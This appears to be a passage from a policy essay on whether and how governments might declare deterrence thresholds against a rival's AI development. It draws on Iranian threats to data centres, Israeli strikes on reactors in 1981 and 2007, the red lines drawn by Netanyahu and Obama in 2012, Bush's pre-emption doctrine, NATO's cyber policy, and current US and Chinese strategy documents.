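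Spreading computing across more sites would also make monitoring harder. A foreign intelligence agency can watch one large desert campus by satellite and estimate its computing power from the electricity and cooling equipment. The total for ten sites, a few of them inside mountains, would be harder to estimate, so a limit of X computing operations would be harder to check. The Emirati plans don't refute Hendrycks and Khoja's point that the largest data centres are hard to hide, since the mountain sites would be for sensitive data such as the military's. But they do show a government looking for ways around that difficulty.

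The redesign is also an example of a state fortifying an AI project for ordinary reasons, because drones have already hit data centres in the UAE. Since March 2026, any country with a large data centre within range of an enemy has had a similar reason to fortify it.

### Threatening by interview

There seems to be no Iranian law or doctrine document behind these threats. Iran has relied on statements, a video and remarks to reporters, which it can produce and change quickly. In October, Rezaei's comments through IRNA, his television interview and Javani's warning about cables all appeared within eleven days. State media could amplify them just as quickly. By 14 October, Press TV's *Inside America's $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026) was describing what further American attacks might put at risk.

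Officials could also choose their audience. Rezaei told CNN that every American family's investments and wealth would be affected (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). That was an appeal to American voters with retirement savings in technology shares, who are not IRNA's audience. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran’s top security official threatens ‘economic crisis’ if US restarts war* noted that he wore an IRGC uniform for the interview. The uniform linked the warning to the force that had claimed the March attacks. Krieg thinks the threats are also meant for the governments in Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Doha, which might talk Washington out of another war to protect their own investments.

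However, nobody edited Rezaei's claim for plausibility, and a government committee would probably have removed the prediction of a crash worse than 1929. *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare* (Stephen N R, 2026) points out that Rezaei offered no evidence for it, that Gulf states have shown they can intercept attacks, and that the United States should have about half of the world's data centre market by 2030. Krieg takes the threat seriously but distinguishes significant disruption, which Iran can cause, from systematic destruction of the Gulf's digital infrastructure.

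There is no good evidence yet that the threats have restrained Washington. On the day the CNN interview appeared, Trump told Axios that there should be no new attack on Iran until Israel had a stable government, according to *Global Times*. He may also have had the data centres in mind, but he did not give them as a reason.

Still, an interview may be enough for this kind of threat. In the earlier example, the state lost 12 units by doing nothing and between 10 and 30 by responding, so without a formal commitment the chance of a response was too low to deter the rival. Suppose instead that the rival has already started a war. Much of the harm that the state feared from responding is happening anyway, so the additional loss from responding might be between 0 and 20. The chance of a response is then 12/20, or 0.60, even without a public statement.

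Iran is in roughly that position, because it is threatening to retaliate in a war that the United States would have restarted. A government declaring an AI deterrence threshold would be threatening to strike first, in peacetime, over research that had not yet hurt anyone, and it would lack Iran's recent record of hitting data centres. The same casual remark to a television interviewer would be much less convincing from a president who had to start the confrontation to keep his word.

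## Red lines announced by leaders: Israel in 1981 and 2012, the United States in 2012

Iran's threats against data centres depended on a war that had already begun. Israel's leaders have gone further by threatening to attack their enemies' nuclear programmes before they produce a bomb, and they have carried out such attacks more than once. Their declarations are the closest historical match to an AI deterrence threshold because they limit what a rival may develop. President Obama announced a red line on Syrian chemical weapons five weeks before Israel's prime minister drew one for Iran. Obama's line applied mainly to the weapons' use, and it failed to prevent a massacre.

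### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad with European help. Menachem Begin's government announced the raid the next day and had its ambassador send the text of the announcement to the UN Security Council. The Government of Israel's *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1981) declared that Israel would under no circumstances "allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction" against its people. People later called this rule the Begin doctrine.

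The announcement passes the four-part test because a government spoke publicly, named an activity, addressed any "enemy" that might attempt it, and promised to defend its citizens "with all the means at our disposal". It came the day after the strike, too late to deter Iraq, so it was aimed at the next country that might want a reactor.

Begin's government also explained why it attacked when it did. It believed that Iraq would start the reactor in July or September, and that bombing it after that would spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad. So the deadline for enforcing the rule was the day the reactor started, well before Iraq could have had a weapon. An AI threshold might have a similar deadline, because destroying a data centre achieves much less once the model is trained and the developer has copied it to other computers.

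The raid was unpopular abroad. The United States condemned it and suspended deliveries of aircraft to Israel, according to an archive's introduction to a statement by the Israel Foreign Ministry (1981). In Hansard's *HC Deb 29 June 1981 vol 7 c287W* (1981), the British minister Douglas Hurd rejected the argument that Iraq and Israel were formally at war, on the grounds that Iraq had not fought Israel since 1973. The Israeli government had chosen a Sunday so that foreign experts would be away, and announced that none had been hurt. But a delegate in the UN Security Council debate said that the bombs had killed a French technician as well as Iraqis.

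Israel's raid also damaged the credibility of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, according to an archivist's note to the IAEA's *Attack on the Iraqi Nuclear Research Centre, 7 June 1981* (1981). Israel had relied on its own intelligence, and its public case implied that inspectors couldn't be trusted to notice a weapons programme.

### Al Kibar, 2007

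Syria built a plutonium reactor anyway, at Al Kibar in its eastern desert. Makovsky (2012) recounts in *The Silent Strike* that Israeli agents broke into the Vienna home of Syria's atomic energy chief in March 2007 and copied about three dozen photographs of the reactor under construction. President Assad knew what had happened to Osirak, so he was presumably counting on secrecy. A government can ignore even a threat it believes if it doubts that it will be caught.

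Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President Bush to destroy Syria's reactor. The CIA was sure that it was a reactor, but had found no plant to extract the plutonium and no work on a warhead. It therefore had only "low confidence" that Syria had a weapons programme, and after the intelligence failure over Iraq, Bush would not attack on that basis. An agency watching an AI project could likewise be certain that a huge data centre exists but much less certain what is running in it.

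Bush offered to send Assad an ultimatum instead, with the five permanent members of the Security Council overseeing the dismantling of the reactor. Olmert refused because Assad could stall until the reactor was running. One of Bush's advisers pointed out that Assad might also put air defences, or a kindergarten, beside it. These objections are a problem for the advice to explain red lines in advance. A state loses little by announcing a general rule, but warning about a particular site gives the target time to protect it.

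Israeli aircraft dropped seventeen tons of explosives on Al Kibar just after midnight on 6 September. Olmert's government said nothing, because officials and the psychologists they consulted thought Assad was less likely to retaliate if he could pretend that nothing important had happened. They called this a "zone of denial". Assad then told the BBC that the planes had hit an unused military building, and Syria did not retaliate. The Arms Control Association's *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor* noted that other governments barely commented, in contrast to the outcry of 1981.

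Israel did not acknowledge its 2007 strike in Syria until 21 March 2018. JTA (2018) reported that it did so partly because two of the leaders involved had written books about the strike. DW's *Israel admits bombing Syria 'nuclear site' in 2007* (2018) suggested that Israel might also be sending a message to Iran. Jewish News' *Israel confirms it carried out strikes on 'Syrian nuclear reactor' site* quoted the military's statement, in which military chief Gadi Eisenkot said in effect that the message had been the same in 1981 and 2007 and would be the same for future enemies.

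A government could likewise declare a rule on AI publicly and enforce it without acknowledging that it had acted. Israel's silence after bombing Syria's reactor in 2007 worked partly because Assad knew exactly what had happened. A laboratory whose training run fails for no obvious reason might not know that a government caused the failure.

### Netanyahu's diagram

On 27 September 2012, Benjamin Netanyahu held up a cartoon of a bomb at the UN General Assembly and drew a red line across it. In *PM Netanyahu's Speech to the United Nations General Assembly in New York*, Netanyahu (2012) divided uranium enrichment into low, medium and high stages and said the line should be drawn before Iran completed the medium stage. He expected Iran to reach that point by the following spring or summer.

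Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 140 other atoms for each atom of uranium-235. Enriching it to 3.5 per cent, roughly Netanyahu's first stage, leaves about 28, and enriching it to 20 per cent, the second stage, leaves four. Most of the work of reaching weapons grade, which is about 90 per cent uranium-235, is therefore done by the end of the second stage.

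Netanyahu gave the public a picture but no quantity. Analysts usually put the threshold at 240 to 250 kilograms of 20 per cent enriched uranium gas, roughly enough for one bomb after further enrichment. BICOM, a British research group on Israel, used 225 kilograms, and the Carnegie Endowment (2013) thought that about 200 might be enough, depending on how Iran arranged its centrifuges, the machines that enrich the gas. Israeli officials widely used the figure of 240 in private, according to Shashank Joshi, a British defence analyst quoted in a Reuters report reproduced by Israel National News.

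Netanyahu chose uranium enrichment for his 2012 red line because the enrichment plants were the only installations "that we can definitely see and credibly target". Iran could make a detonator in a workshop the size of a classroom, and no intelligence agency could be sure of finding it. Computing power is the nearest equivalent in AI because it needs large buildings and a lot of electricity, while a few people in an office can develop a better algorithm.

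Netanyahu also stressed that his figures came from IAEA reports that anybody could read online, so Iran and every other government in the hall could check how close Iran was to the line.

Netanyahu's threat was less explicit than people remember. He said where the line "should be drawn" and predicted that Iran would back down, but he didn't say that Israel would attack if it refused. The Christian Science Monitor's *Benjamin Netanyahu* reported that Washington had declined to set an ultimatum. The speech was partly an appeal to Obama to enforce the line. The word "target" implied a response, as did Israel's record at Osirak and, for those who believed press reports, at Al Kibar. The line also reassured Iran to some extent because, as BICOM observed, placing it at least six months away signalled that Israel would not openly attack before then.

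### Iran's stock after the speech

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2012), dated four weeks before the speech, put Iran's stock of 20 per cent enriched gas at 91 kilograms. The agency issued further reports under the same title in November 2012, May 2013 and November 2013. The Arms Control Association's *A First Look at the February 2013 IAEA Report on Iran* (2013) summarises the February report. The August 2013 figures follow from the increases listed in the November 2013 report. The last column is a calculation of what the stock would have been if Iran had stopped converting the gas into solid uranium oxide after August 2012.

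| Report | Total produced (kg) | Held as gas (kg) | Held as gas without further conversion (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | 189 | 91 | 91 |
| November 2012 | 233 | 135 | 135 |
| February 2013 | 280 | 167 | 182 |
| May 2013 | 324 | 182 | 226 |
| August 2013 | 373 | 186 | 275 |
| November 2013 | 410 | 196 | 312 |

Iran kept enriching at about the same rate, but it converted about 116 kilograms more, and its stock levelled off below 200 kilograms. Without that conversion, the stock would have passed 240 kilograms around June 2013, when Netanyahu had predicted it would.

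The timing makes it hard to credit Netanyahu's speech for Iran's conversion of the gas, which began nine months earlier, in December 2011. Iran had already set aside 96 kilograms for conversion by August 2012, and the figure was the same in the November report, so the first weeks after the speech brought no extra conversion. Iran also had a civilian reason, since it was making fuel for a research reactor in Tehran, as JTA's *Iran converting enriched uranium to reactor fuel* (2013) reported. But conversion sped up in 2013 as the stock neared the line, and the need for research fuel alone doesn't explain that very well.

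Sanctions were also hurting Iran. Netanyahu acknowledged in his speech that they had cut its oil exports and hit its economy hard, but complained that they had not stopped the nuclear programme. Sanctions are a good explanation for why Iran wanted a deal, but they don't explain well why it kept enriching uranium while holding its stock below a particular level.

Diplomacy eventually removed the stock. An interim agreement with six powers, dated 24 November 2013, required Iran to dilute or convert all its 20 per cent gas within six months, and in its next report the IAEA (2014) found 161 kilograms left. Netanyahu called the agreement a "historic mistake", although the Belfer Center's *Did Obama Best Bibi's Red Line* (2013) argued that by his own measure he should have welcomed it. Iran faced all these pressures at once, so their effects cannot be separated cleanly, but most likely the red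 line helped to hold the stock down for a year, while sanctions gave Iran a reason to negotiate it away.

The line also left Iran free to advance in other ways. Iran increased the number of standard centrifuges at Natanz, its main enrichment plant, from 10,414 in November 2012 to 15,420 a year later. It also installed about a thousand of a newer model but had not yet started them. With more centrifuges, Iran could turn the same stock into bomb material faster. Al-Monitor's *During Kazhakstan Talks the Six Powers Blinked First* (2013) described Iran as moving at full speed towards the line without crossing it.

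Even with a numerical limit, people disagreed about whether Iran had complied. In April 2013 Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, said that Iran had crossed the line, and Netanyahu said it had not, according to The Forward's *Benjamin Netanyahu Insists Iran Hasn’t Crossed Israel’s Nuclear Red Line*. Yadlin argued that the oxide should count because Iran could turn it back within a week, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Yadlin*. A limit on computing would lead to the same kind of disagreement, for instance over whether to count chips that a laboratory had bought but not switched on.

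### Obama's answer to a reporter

Obama stated his red line at an unscheduled press appearance on 20 August 2012, where he also discussed a Senate candidate's remarks about rape. Chuck Todd of NBC asked whether he envisaged using the American military in Syria, if only to keep its chemical weapons safe. In the same question, Todd asked about Mitt Romney's tax returns. Obama answered the tax question first. According to the White House transcript, he then said that a red line would be "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", which would "change my calculus". Moments later he warned of "enormous consequences".

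Assad could not tell from Obama's words how many weapons counted as "a whole bunch", or what Obama would do once his calculus had changed. Others soon made the commitment sound firmer. The Los Angeles Times' *Obama warns Syria against using chemical or biological weapons* (2012) reported a red line for American military intervention. The World's *Obama administration draws bright red line, warns Syria against using, moving WMDs* (2013) reported officials' explanation that Syria could still move weapons to secure them, and that only large movements that left them open to capture would count. By April 2013 the White House was telling senators in writing that the use of chemical weapons was a red line, without the qualifier "a whole bunch".

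The Arms Control Association reported that the Pentagon had completed initial plans for securing Syria's chemical weapons if Assad's government collapsed. The Pentagon had planned less for punishing a government that had used the weapons and was still in power.

On 21 August 2013, a year and a day after the remark, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, an area outside Damascus, and killed hundreds of people (more than 1,400, by the American estimate). Nine days later Obama (2013), in *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With President Toomas Hendrik Ilves of Estonia*, said his government had high confidence in its assessment, which blamed the Syrian government for the attack. The next day he said he favoured a strike but would ask Congress first.

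Congress was reluctant, and Time's *Obama Admits Public Opposition To Syria Strike (Transcript)* reported that voters were too. Many Americans in 2013 would have punished Obama for following through on his threat, contrary to the assumption in theories of audience costs that the public punishes a leader for backing down.

At a press conference in early September, Obama said, "my credibility is not on the line", in remarks quoted in Legal Insurrection's *Two Red Lines* (2013). He said the credibility of Congress and the international community was at stake, because the world had long condemned chemical weapons. This recast his threat as a shared prohibition. Governments had agreed to that prohibition but had never agreed on who would bomb a country that broke it.

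Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and Obama asked Congress to postpone the vote. On 14 September the United States and Russia agreed on a plan. Syria joined the treaty banning the weapons, and by mid-2014 it had handed over its declared stock of about 1,300 tonnes.

### Failure or successful coercion?

Obama's remark in 2012 was meant to deter Assad from using chemical weapons, and it failed. In 2013 Obama threatened strikes to punish Assad for using them and deter him from doing it again, and the threat produced a disarmament deal that hardly anyone had expected. Critics therefore have a point when they say that Obama drew a line, watched Assad cross it and did nothing. His defenders also have a point when they say that he got more by threatening than he could have got by bombing, since missiles cannot safely destroy stores of nerve agent. The deal was incomplete,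 however, and in April 2017 Syrian aircraft attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin. President Trump responded by firing cruise missiles at the airbase they had flown from.

A second chance of that kind would be less likely with AI. Inspectors could weigh Syria's chemicals and ship them abroad, but a government that agreed to surrender a dangerous model could hand over the data centre and keep a copy of the model on a few disks.

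Political scientists disagree about whether backing down damages a state's reputation. Sceptics such as Daryl Press found that leaders in past crises judged their opponents by power and interests, and paid little attention to whether those opponents had backed down before. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain studied American crises since the Second World War and concluded that the success of a threat did not depend on whether the United States had carried out earlier ones.

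Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo disagree in *Revisiting Reputation*. They argue that setting reputation against interests is misleading, because observers infer a state's interests partly from its past behaviour. Studying only crises can also miss the value of a reputation for firmness, because rivals may never challenge a state that has one. Their statistical work links a state's past behaviour to whether others later start disputes with it. They restated the case against Pfundstein Chamberlain in *What American Credibility Myth?*, published in War on the Rocks. She replied there that she had tested only a narrow claim, the one critics rely on when they say that the failure to bomb Syria emboldened Vladimir Putin to invade Ukraine.

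That claim is hard to test because Putin had much more at stake in Ukraine than the United States had in Syria, and might well have invaded anyway. In a Cato Institute interview, Joshua Byun used surveys taken after the 2021 American withdrawal from Afghanistan to argue that a country can be credible without a general reputation for resolve. But Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler (2020), in *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, see the newer research as a step towards agreement that reputation matters, though more under some conditions than others. Casler wrote elsewhere that the evidence supports neither the doomsayers nor those who see no cause for worry.

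This suggests that a leader who failed to enforce a first AI threshold would lose some credibility, mostly on AI and with the rival it was addressed to. The loss would still be serious, because a second AI threshold would probably be addressed to the same rival.

### What a leader would need for AI

A speech is more likely to work if it sets the line at a quantity people can measure. An AI laboratory can count the computing operations it uses, and outsiders can roughly estimate the number. But while physics links 240 kilograms of enriched gas to one bomb, nobody knows how many operations lead to superintelligence, and that number falls as algorithms improve. If Iran is a guide, a rival would stop a little short of the limit and keep building data centres.

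The limit also needs an inspector that both sides accept. Netanyahu could quote the IAEA because Iran let the agency measure its declared stock, even while refusing it access to Parchin, a military site where the agency suspected past weapons research. No such body has access to both American and Chinese AI laboratories. The incident channel of 2026 relies on each government to report its own accidents. An inspector may also lose access once the limit is enforced. By early September 2025, after the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites that year, the IAEA had access to only one of the facilities it was supposed to monitor, the Bushehr power plant (IAEA, 2025).

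Preparation is the easiest of these to supply. Before the speech, officials can agree on the wording, decide what counts as a breach and plan the response. President Bush's 2002 speech at West Point came a few months before his government published the same idea as a strategy. No government is known to have done this work for AI. Trump's Super Intelligence Force could start it, and the scenario exercise that Stokes recommends would be a large part of it. Trump often speaks without a text, so he could easily announce a threshold before his officials had prepared one.

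Finally, the speaker must be able to carry out the response, which depends partly on domestic politics. Israel had the aircraft and a cabinet willing to use them in 1981 and 2007. Obama had the missiles to strike Syria but lacked the votes in Congress. The United States and China could both damage a data centre, and Iran's drones have shown that less powerful countries can too. But an American or Chinese strike on the other would be more dangerous than Israel's attacks on the Iraqi and Syrian reactors, because both countries have nuclear weapons and Iraq and Syria had none. Sanctions would be safer, but Washington already restricts the chips China most wants, so it has less left to threaten.

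A leader could word a threat and plan the response alone, but inspectors would need the rival's consent. An early threat over AI would therefore probably rely on intelligence gathered by the government making it, as Israel's did in 1981, and other governments would have to decide whether to believe that intelligence.

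## Thresholds set in doctrine documents

A threshold declared in a doctrine document should be better prepared than one declared in an unplanned remark, but it will probably be vaguer. A doctrine document sets out what a government's armed forces are for and when it might use them, and it normally goes through months of official review. President Obama drew his red line on Syria in reply to a reporter, and nobody had agreed beforehand how many chemical weapons counted as "a whole bunch". American pre-emption in 2002 and NATO's cyber policy in 2014 suggest that the public may also hear about a doctrine document's threshold before the document is published.

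### How officials write and read them

In the United States, the most senior of these documents is the president's National Security Strategy, which Congress required in the Goldwater–Nichols Act of 1986. An encyclopedia article, *National Security Strategy (United States)*, describes it as "purposely general in content", with the detail left to supporting documents such as the National Defense Strategy. According to KCSI's *The 2026 U.S. National Defense Strategy*, the Secretary of Defense must give Congress a classified defence strategy every four years with an unclassified summary, so the public sees only the summary.

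*The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that Congress asked for a classified defense strategy because it thought the public ones avoided hard choices. The public documents have since shrunk from an average of 86 pages to 18. CSIS could not tell whether the Trump administration has issued a classified version.

The timing of a defence strategy's publication depends on politics as well as the schedule. A draft of the latest strategy was reportedly circulating by late September 2025, but the Pentagon did not release it until 23 January 2026. Arguments over China reportedly delayed both it and the president's strategy while the administration was negotiating over trade. The Biden administration took a year and a half to produce its defence strategy because Russia's invasion of Ukraine forced a rewrite.

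Suppose an official proposes this sentence: "The United States will act to stop any Chinese laboratory that conducts fully automated AI research above X operations." The intelligence agencies object that they couldn't tell when a laboratory had passed X. The Treasury, in the middle of trade talks, wants China's name removed. The Pentagon's lawyers worry that "act to stop" will be read as a promise to use force. They can all accept "The United States will not allow any adversary to gain a dangerous advantage through AI", which is compatible with almost any policy. The original sentence might be kept in a classified annex, where it would guide American planners but wouldn't deter other countries, because they wouldn't see it.

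Foreign analysts know that drafters bargain over wording, so they compare each new text with earlier ones. The 2026 US defence strategy doesn't mention Taiwan, although the president's strategy, published the month before, discusses Taiwan's defence at some length. An analyst in Beijing has to decide whether the omission was a concession, a way to save space or an accident.

### Pre-emption, June to September 2002

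On 1 June 2002, President George W. Bush spoke to graduating cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Without naming any country, he warned of "unbalanced dictators with weapons of mass destruction" and asked Americans to be ready for "pre-emptive action when necessary" (Bush, 2002, *Graduation Speech at West Point*). He had hinted at the idea in January and told aides he wanted to be more "explicit" this time, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bush's Big Speech*.

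Bush signed his National Security Strategy on 17 September and sent it to Congress three days later, according to the Acronym Institute's *'A Distinctly American Internationalism'* (2002). The cadets had heard the policy more than three months before Congress could read it. The speech may have previewed the strategy, because PBS NewsHour's *White House Sends National Security Strategy to Congress* (2002) reported that the strategy had been taking shape since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

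The relevant White House chapter, *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, opens with a passage from the West Point speech and adds a legal argument. International law has long allowed a state to strike first against an imminent attack, which lawyers usually identified by the visible massing of armies, navies and air forces. The chapter proposes to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to weapons that an enemy could hide and use without warning. It says the United States "will, if necessary, act preemptively", even if it doesn't know when or where the enemy will attack. The next paragraph adds that the country "will not use force in all cases".

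The strategy passes the four-part test. It names an activity (seeking weapons of mass destruction), addresses "rogue states" (such as Iraq and North Korea) and terrorists, and promises force. The speech arguably passed too, so the document mainly added the legal argument and the hedge.

Steinberg, O'Hanlon and Rice (2002) argued in *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption* that the 2002 National Security Strategy was a mistake. They objected that Bush was stretching pre-emption to cover preventive war, in which a state attacks a threat that may only develop later. They also thought his speeches had probably intimidated enemies as much as words could. Writing the idea into doctrine might do little more than warn those enemies to hide likely American targets and give other countries an excuse for their own attacks. India had come close to attacking Pakistan that spring, and its finance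 minister had since welcomed the new American emphasis on pre-emption.

Bush's officials also had to explain the document after its release. In a speech in New York on 1 October, the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, limited pre-emption mainly to grave threats and to cases where other remedies had failed.

Later events partly support the critics. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 and found no stockpiles of the weapons it had gone to remove. North Korea, whose concealed programme would have been hard to bomb, tested a nuclear device in 2006. Libya, however, gave up its weapons programmes in December 2003. Bush's supporters credited the example of Iraq, though Libya had also been trying for years to escape sanctions.

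The doctrine also did not oblige Bush to act. In 2007 he declined to bomb Syria's reactor because the intelligence was doubtful, even though his strategy had accepted acting under uncertainty. He did not break his word, since he had said that he would not use force in every case.

A hedge of this kind weakens a threat. In the earlier example, a formal commitment made doing nothing 5 units more embarrassing, which raised the chance of a response to 0.35 and deterred the rival. If a hedge removes 3 of those units, the state responds only if the cost is below 14. The chance of a response falls to 0.20 and the rival's expected penalty falls to 8, which is less than its gain of 10, so it crosses the threshold.

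But a government can also use a doctrine document to order preparations. The 2002 strategy promised better intelligence, close coordination with allies and forces capable of rapid, precise operations. If preparations like these cut the cost of responding by 4 units, to between 6 and 26, the chance of a response rises to 0.40 and the rival holds back despite the hedge. A government could therefore deter more by writing a vague sentence about AI and funding the means to enforce it than by writing a precise sentence alone.

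### NATO's cyber threshold, 2014

Under Article 5 of NATO's 1949 founding treaty, an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all. The treaty does not mention computers. In 2007, hackers disrupted banks and telecommunications in Estonia, a NATO member since 2004, and many people suspected Russia.

NATO's defence ministers approved a new cyber policy in June 2014, three months before a summit in Wales. Jamie Shea, a NATO official responsible for emerging threats, told the technology site ZDNet that the policy covered cyberattacks under Article 5 for the first time, but did not specify how severe an attack had to be or how NATO would respond (reposted by Strategic Study India, 2014). On 31 August, Sanger (2014) reported in the New York Times article *NATO Set to Ratify Pledge on Joint Defense* that leaders would probably ratify the policy that week, and that Russia was its most obvious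 target. The leaders at the summit were therefore endorsing a policy that officials had already drafted, approved and described to the press.

In paragraph 72 of a very long declaration, NATO's leaders affirmed that cyber defence was part of collective defence, because a cyber attack could be "as harmful to modern societies as a conventional attack". Their governing council would decide whether to invoke Article 5 "on a case-by-case basis".

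This left both the line and the response undefined, and NATO officials defended the ambiguity. At the summit, a senior spokesperson said it could itself deter attackers, according to International Business Times UK's *Nato Summit 2014* (2014). Sorin Ducaru, Shea's superior, offered a better argument in November when he said that Article 5 "was never designed to be triggered by a certain threshold", and that the allies had invoked it only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which its drafters had never imagined (Breaking Defense's *NATO's Hews To Strategic Ambiguity On Cyber Deterrence* (2014)). A precise list of cyberattacks drawn up in 2014 would probably have become outdated.

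A vague text was also easier for 28 governments to accept, but it postponed their disagreements until a crisis. The council acts by consensus. If each of the 28 were 98 per cent likely to support a response, and they decided independently, all of them would agree only about 57 per cent of the time. (In practice they would influence one another, and any of them could respond alone.)

Later summits widened the policy. In June 2016 NATO declared cyberspace a domain of military operations, like land, sea and air. Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg announced, "We have decided that a cyber attack can trigger Article 5". Breaking Defense's *NATO Declares Cyber A Domain; NATO SecGen Waves Off Trump* (2016) reported this as a first, although NATO had made the same decision at Wales almost two years earlier. In 2021, leaders meeting in Brussels added that "significant malicious cumulative cyber activities"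 might sometimes amount to an armed attack. Digital Watch's *Cyberattacks now can invoke Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty* quotes the new wording, but its headline better describes the 2014 decision. Evidently even people who follow the subject can miss a threshold buried in a summit declaration, which is a drawback if the threshold is meant as a warning.

The 2021 addition deals with a rival who stays below the threshold. If NATO would respond to 20 units of damage, an attacker could inflict 3 units ten times, for a total of 30, without provoking a response, unless the allies add the attacks together. A computing limit has the same weakness. If the limit is X, five Chinese laboratories could each conduct fully automated research at 0.8X, for a total of 4X, without any of them crossing it.

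In Wales, NATO set a use threshold, which covers attacks but not the building of cyberweapons. Its wording seems to cover a cyberattack carried out by AI agents. Extending it to AI development would be much harder, because training a model is not an attack. The allies might have to rely on Article 4, which lets a member that feels threatened call for consultations but commits the allies only to holding them.

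### A rival's AI in the current texts

None of the main American strategy texts declares an AI deterrence threshold. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) is dated November and was released in December. The defence strategy followed in January, two weeks after the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, issued its AI strategy memorandum. DefenseScoop's *New U.S. defense strategy ‘barely mentions technology’* (2026) examined how the defence strategy relates to AI. In June Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper published by China's State Council Information Office on 27 November 2025, discusses AI among other emerging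 technologies.

| Text | Relevant wording | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| US National Security Strategy | Washington "cannot allow any nation to become so dominant" as to endanger American interests | The balance of power in general |
| US National Defense Strategy | No threshold; one mention of AI | Modernising arms production |
| Department of War memorandum | "dynamic pressure with interpretable results" | A project to transform deterrence |
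| NSPM-11 | "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries" | An American goal |
| Chinese white paper | Military uses of AI and other technologies pose "new challenges to global strategic stability" | A concern, with no response attached |

The line about dominance is the closest of these to a threshold. It doesn't mention AI, but a country that alone had superintelligence would presumably be dominant, so an American official could later cite the sentence as existing policy. In the same paragraph, the United States "rejects the ill-fated concept of global domination" for itself, which is roughly the assurance that Schelling thought a threat needed. A Chinese reader might struggle to reconcile that with the "decisive and enduring" advantage that Trump promised seven months later.

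The document reaffirms the American position on Taiwan and calls it declaratory policy, so its drafters clearly knew how to write such policy. It also sets a firmer limit for the Americas, where the United States "will deny" outside competitors the ability to position "threatening capabilities" or control "strategically vital assets". A large Chinese-owned AI data centre could fall under that wording in Brazil but would not in Shanghai, because the limit depends on where the computers are and not on what they can do.

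The defence strategy is milder. Stacie Pettyjohn of CNAS told DefenseScoop that it mentions AI once, "for factories, not warfighting". Bloomberg Government's *US Defense Strategy Downplays Threat of Confrontation With China* (2026) quotes it as saying that the Pentagon wants to deter China, but not "for purposes of dominating, humiliating, or strangling" it. CSIS points out that the strategy never specifies which Chinese actions the Pentagon wants to deter.

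The phrase about "dynamic pressure" in the Department of War's memorandum describes Project Grant, one of seven showcase AI projects. It probably refers to using AI to pressure adversaries and measure how they react, rather than deterring them from building AI. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, signed the memorandum on 9 January and gave a speech on the same agenda three days later, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Bush gave the speech first and issued the document later in 2002, but Hegseth was instructing his own department, not warning a foreign government.

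Hegseth told the department to treat moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment" (alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what its makers intend). A Chinese official could quote that instruction, with little added, to justify a threshold against reckless American AI projects.

NSPM-11 orders some of the work an American threshold would need. The Director of National Intelligence must prioritize collecting intelligence on foreign AI that threatens national security, and the Secretary of State must plan how to share the findings with allies. Trump also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, which put the deadline in September 2026. The annex could in principle describe a response to a Chinese breakthrough, but a secret threshold wouldn't count as a declaration.

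The same memorandum shows how easily a president can discard doctrine. It rescinded the AI memorandum that Biden had signed about twenty months earlier, in October 2024. *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (Sullivan, 2024) had introduced Biden's memorandum as the country's "first-ever strategy" of its kind. Biden's memorandum addressed AI and nuclear launches, but the public text of Trump's doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Congress's provision on AI and nuclear launches, passed in December 2024, did not depend on either memorandum.

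China's new white paper on arms control follows papers from 1995 and 2005 and is the first with a full chapter on emerging fields such as AI, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*. It refers to the United States as "a certain country". In the passage on American missile defence, China promises to "resolutely counter any acts that threaten or undermine its core interests", which implies a response to missile defence rather than AI.

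The white paper also commits China to "striking only after being attacked". Hu Xijin's proposed threat, to retaliate if someone bombs Chinese data centres, would fit this principle. A threat to sabotage an American laboratory before it reached superintelligence would not, unless Beijing argued that the research was a kind of attack. Russia's nuclear doctrine would be similarly hard to apply, because a foreign AI project is not a conventional attack on Russia's sovereignty or territory.

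### The likeliest document

The next American defence strategy isn't due until 2030 under the four-year rule, though a new president could bring it forward. Even then, it would be an unlikely place to declare a first threshold. CSIS thinks the Pentagon was reluctant to take a position on anything before Trump did in the 2026 edition, which refers to him 47 times. China's last two arms-control papers were twenty years apart. NATO's leaders meet more often, but Article 5 gives them no basis for a statement about research.

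A presidential memorandum is a better candidate because it needs only one signature and follows no publication cycle. Trump's Super Intelligence Force is preparing recommendations on the federal government's role, and a memorandum would be a natural way to adopt them. NSPM-11 is a model, with a public text for general policy and an annex for anything officials want to keep secret.

The public sentence might be "The United States will not allow any nation to gain a super intelligence advantage that threatens our interests." It would differ from the existing line on dominance by only a few words, so the agencies might not argue over it for long. It would barely pass the four-part test. But the administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so China could not tell which advantage the sentence meant. The computing limits and the list of responses would probably be in the annex.

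### Why drafters might leave it out

The trade talks are the most immediate reason. If arguments over China could delay two general strategies, a sentence threatening Chinese laboratories would have little chance of being published during a negotiation.

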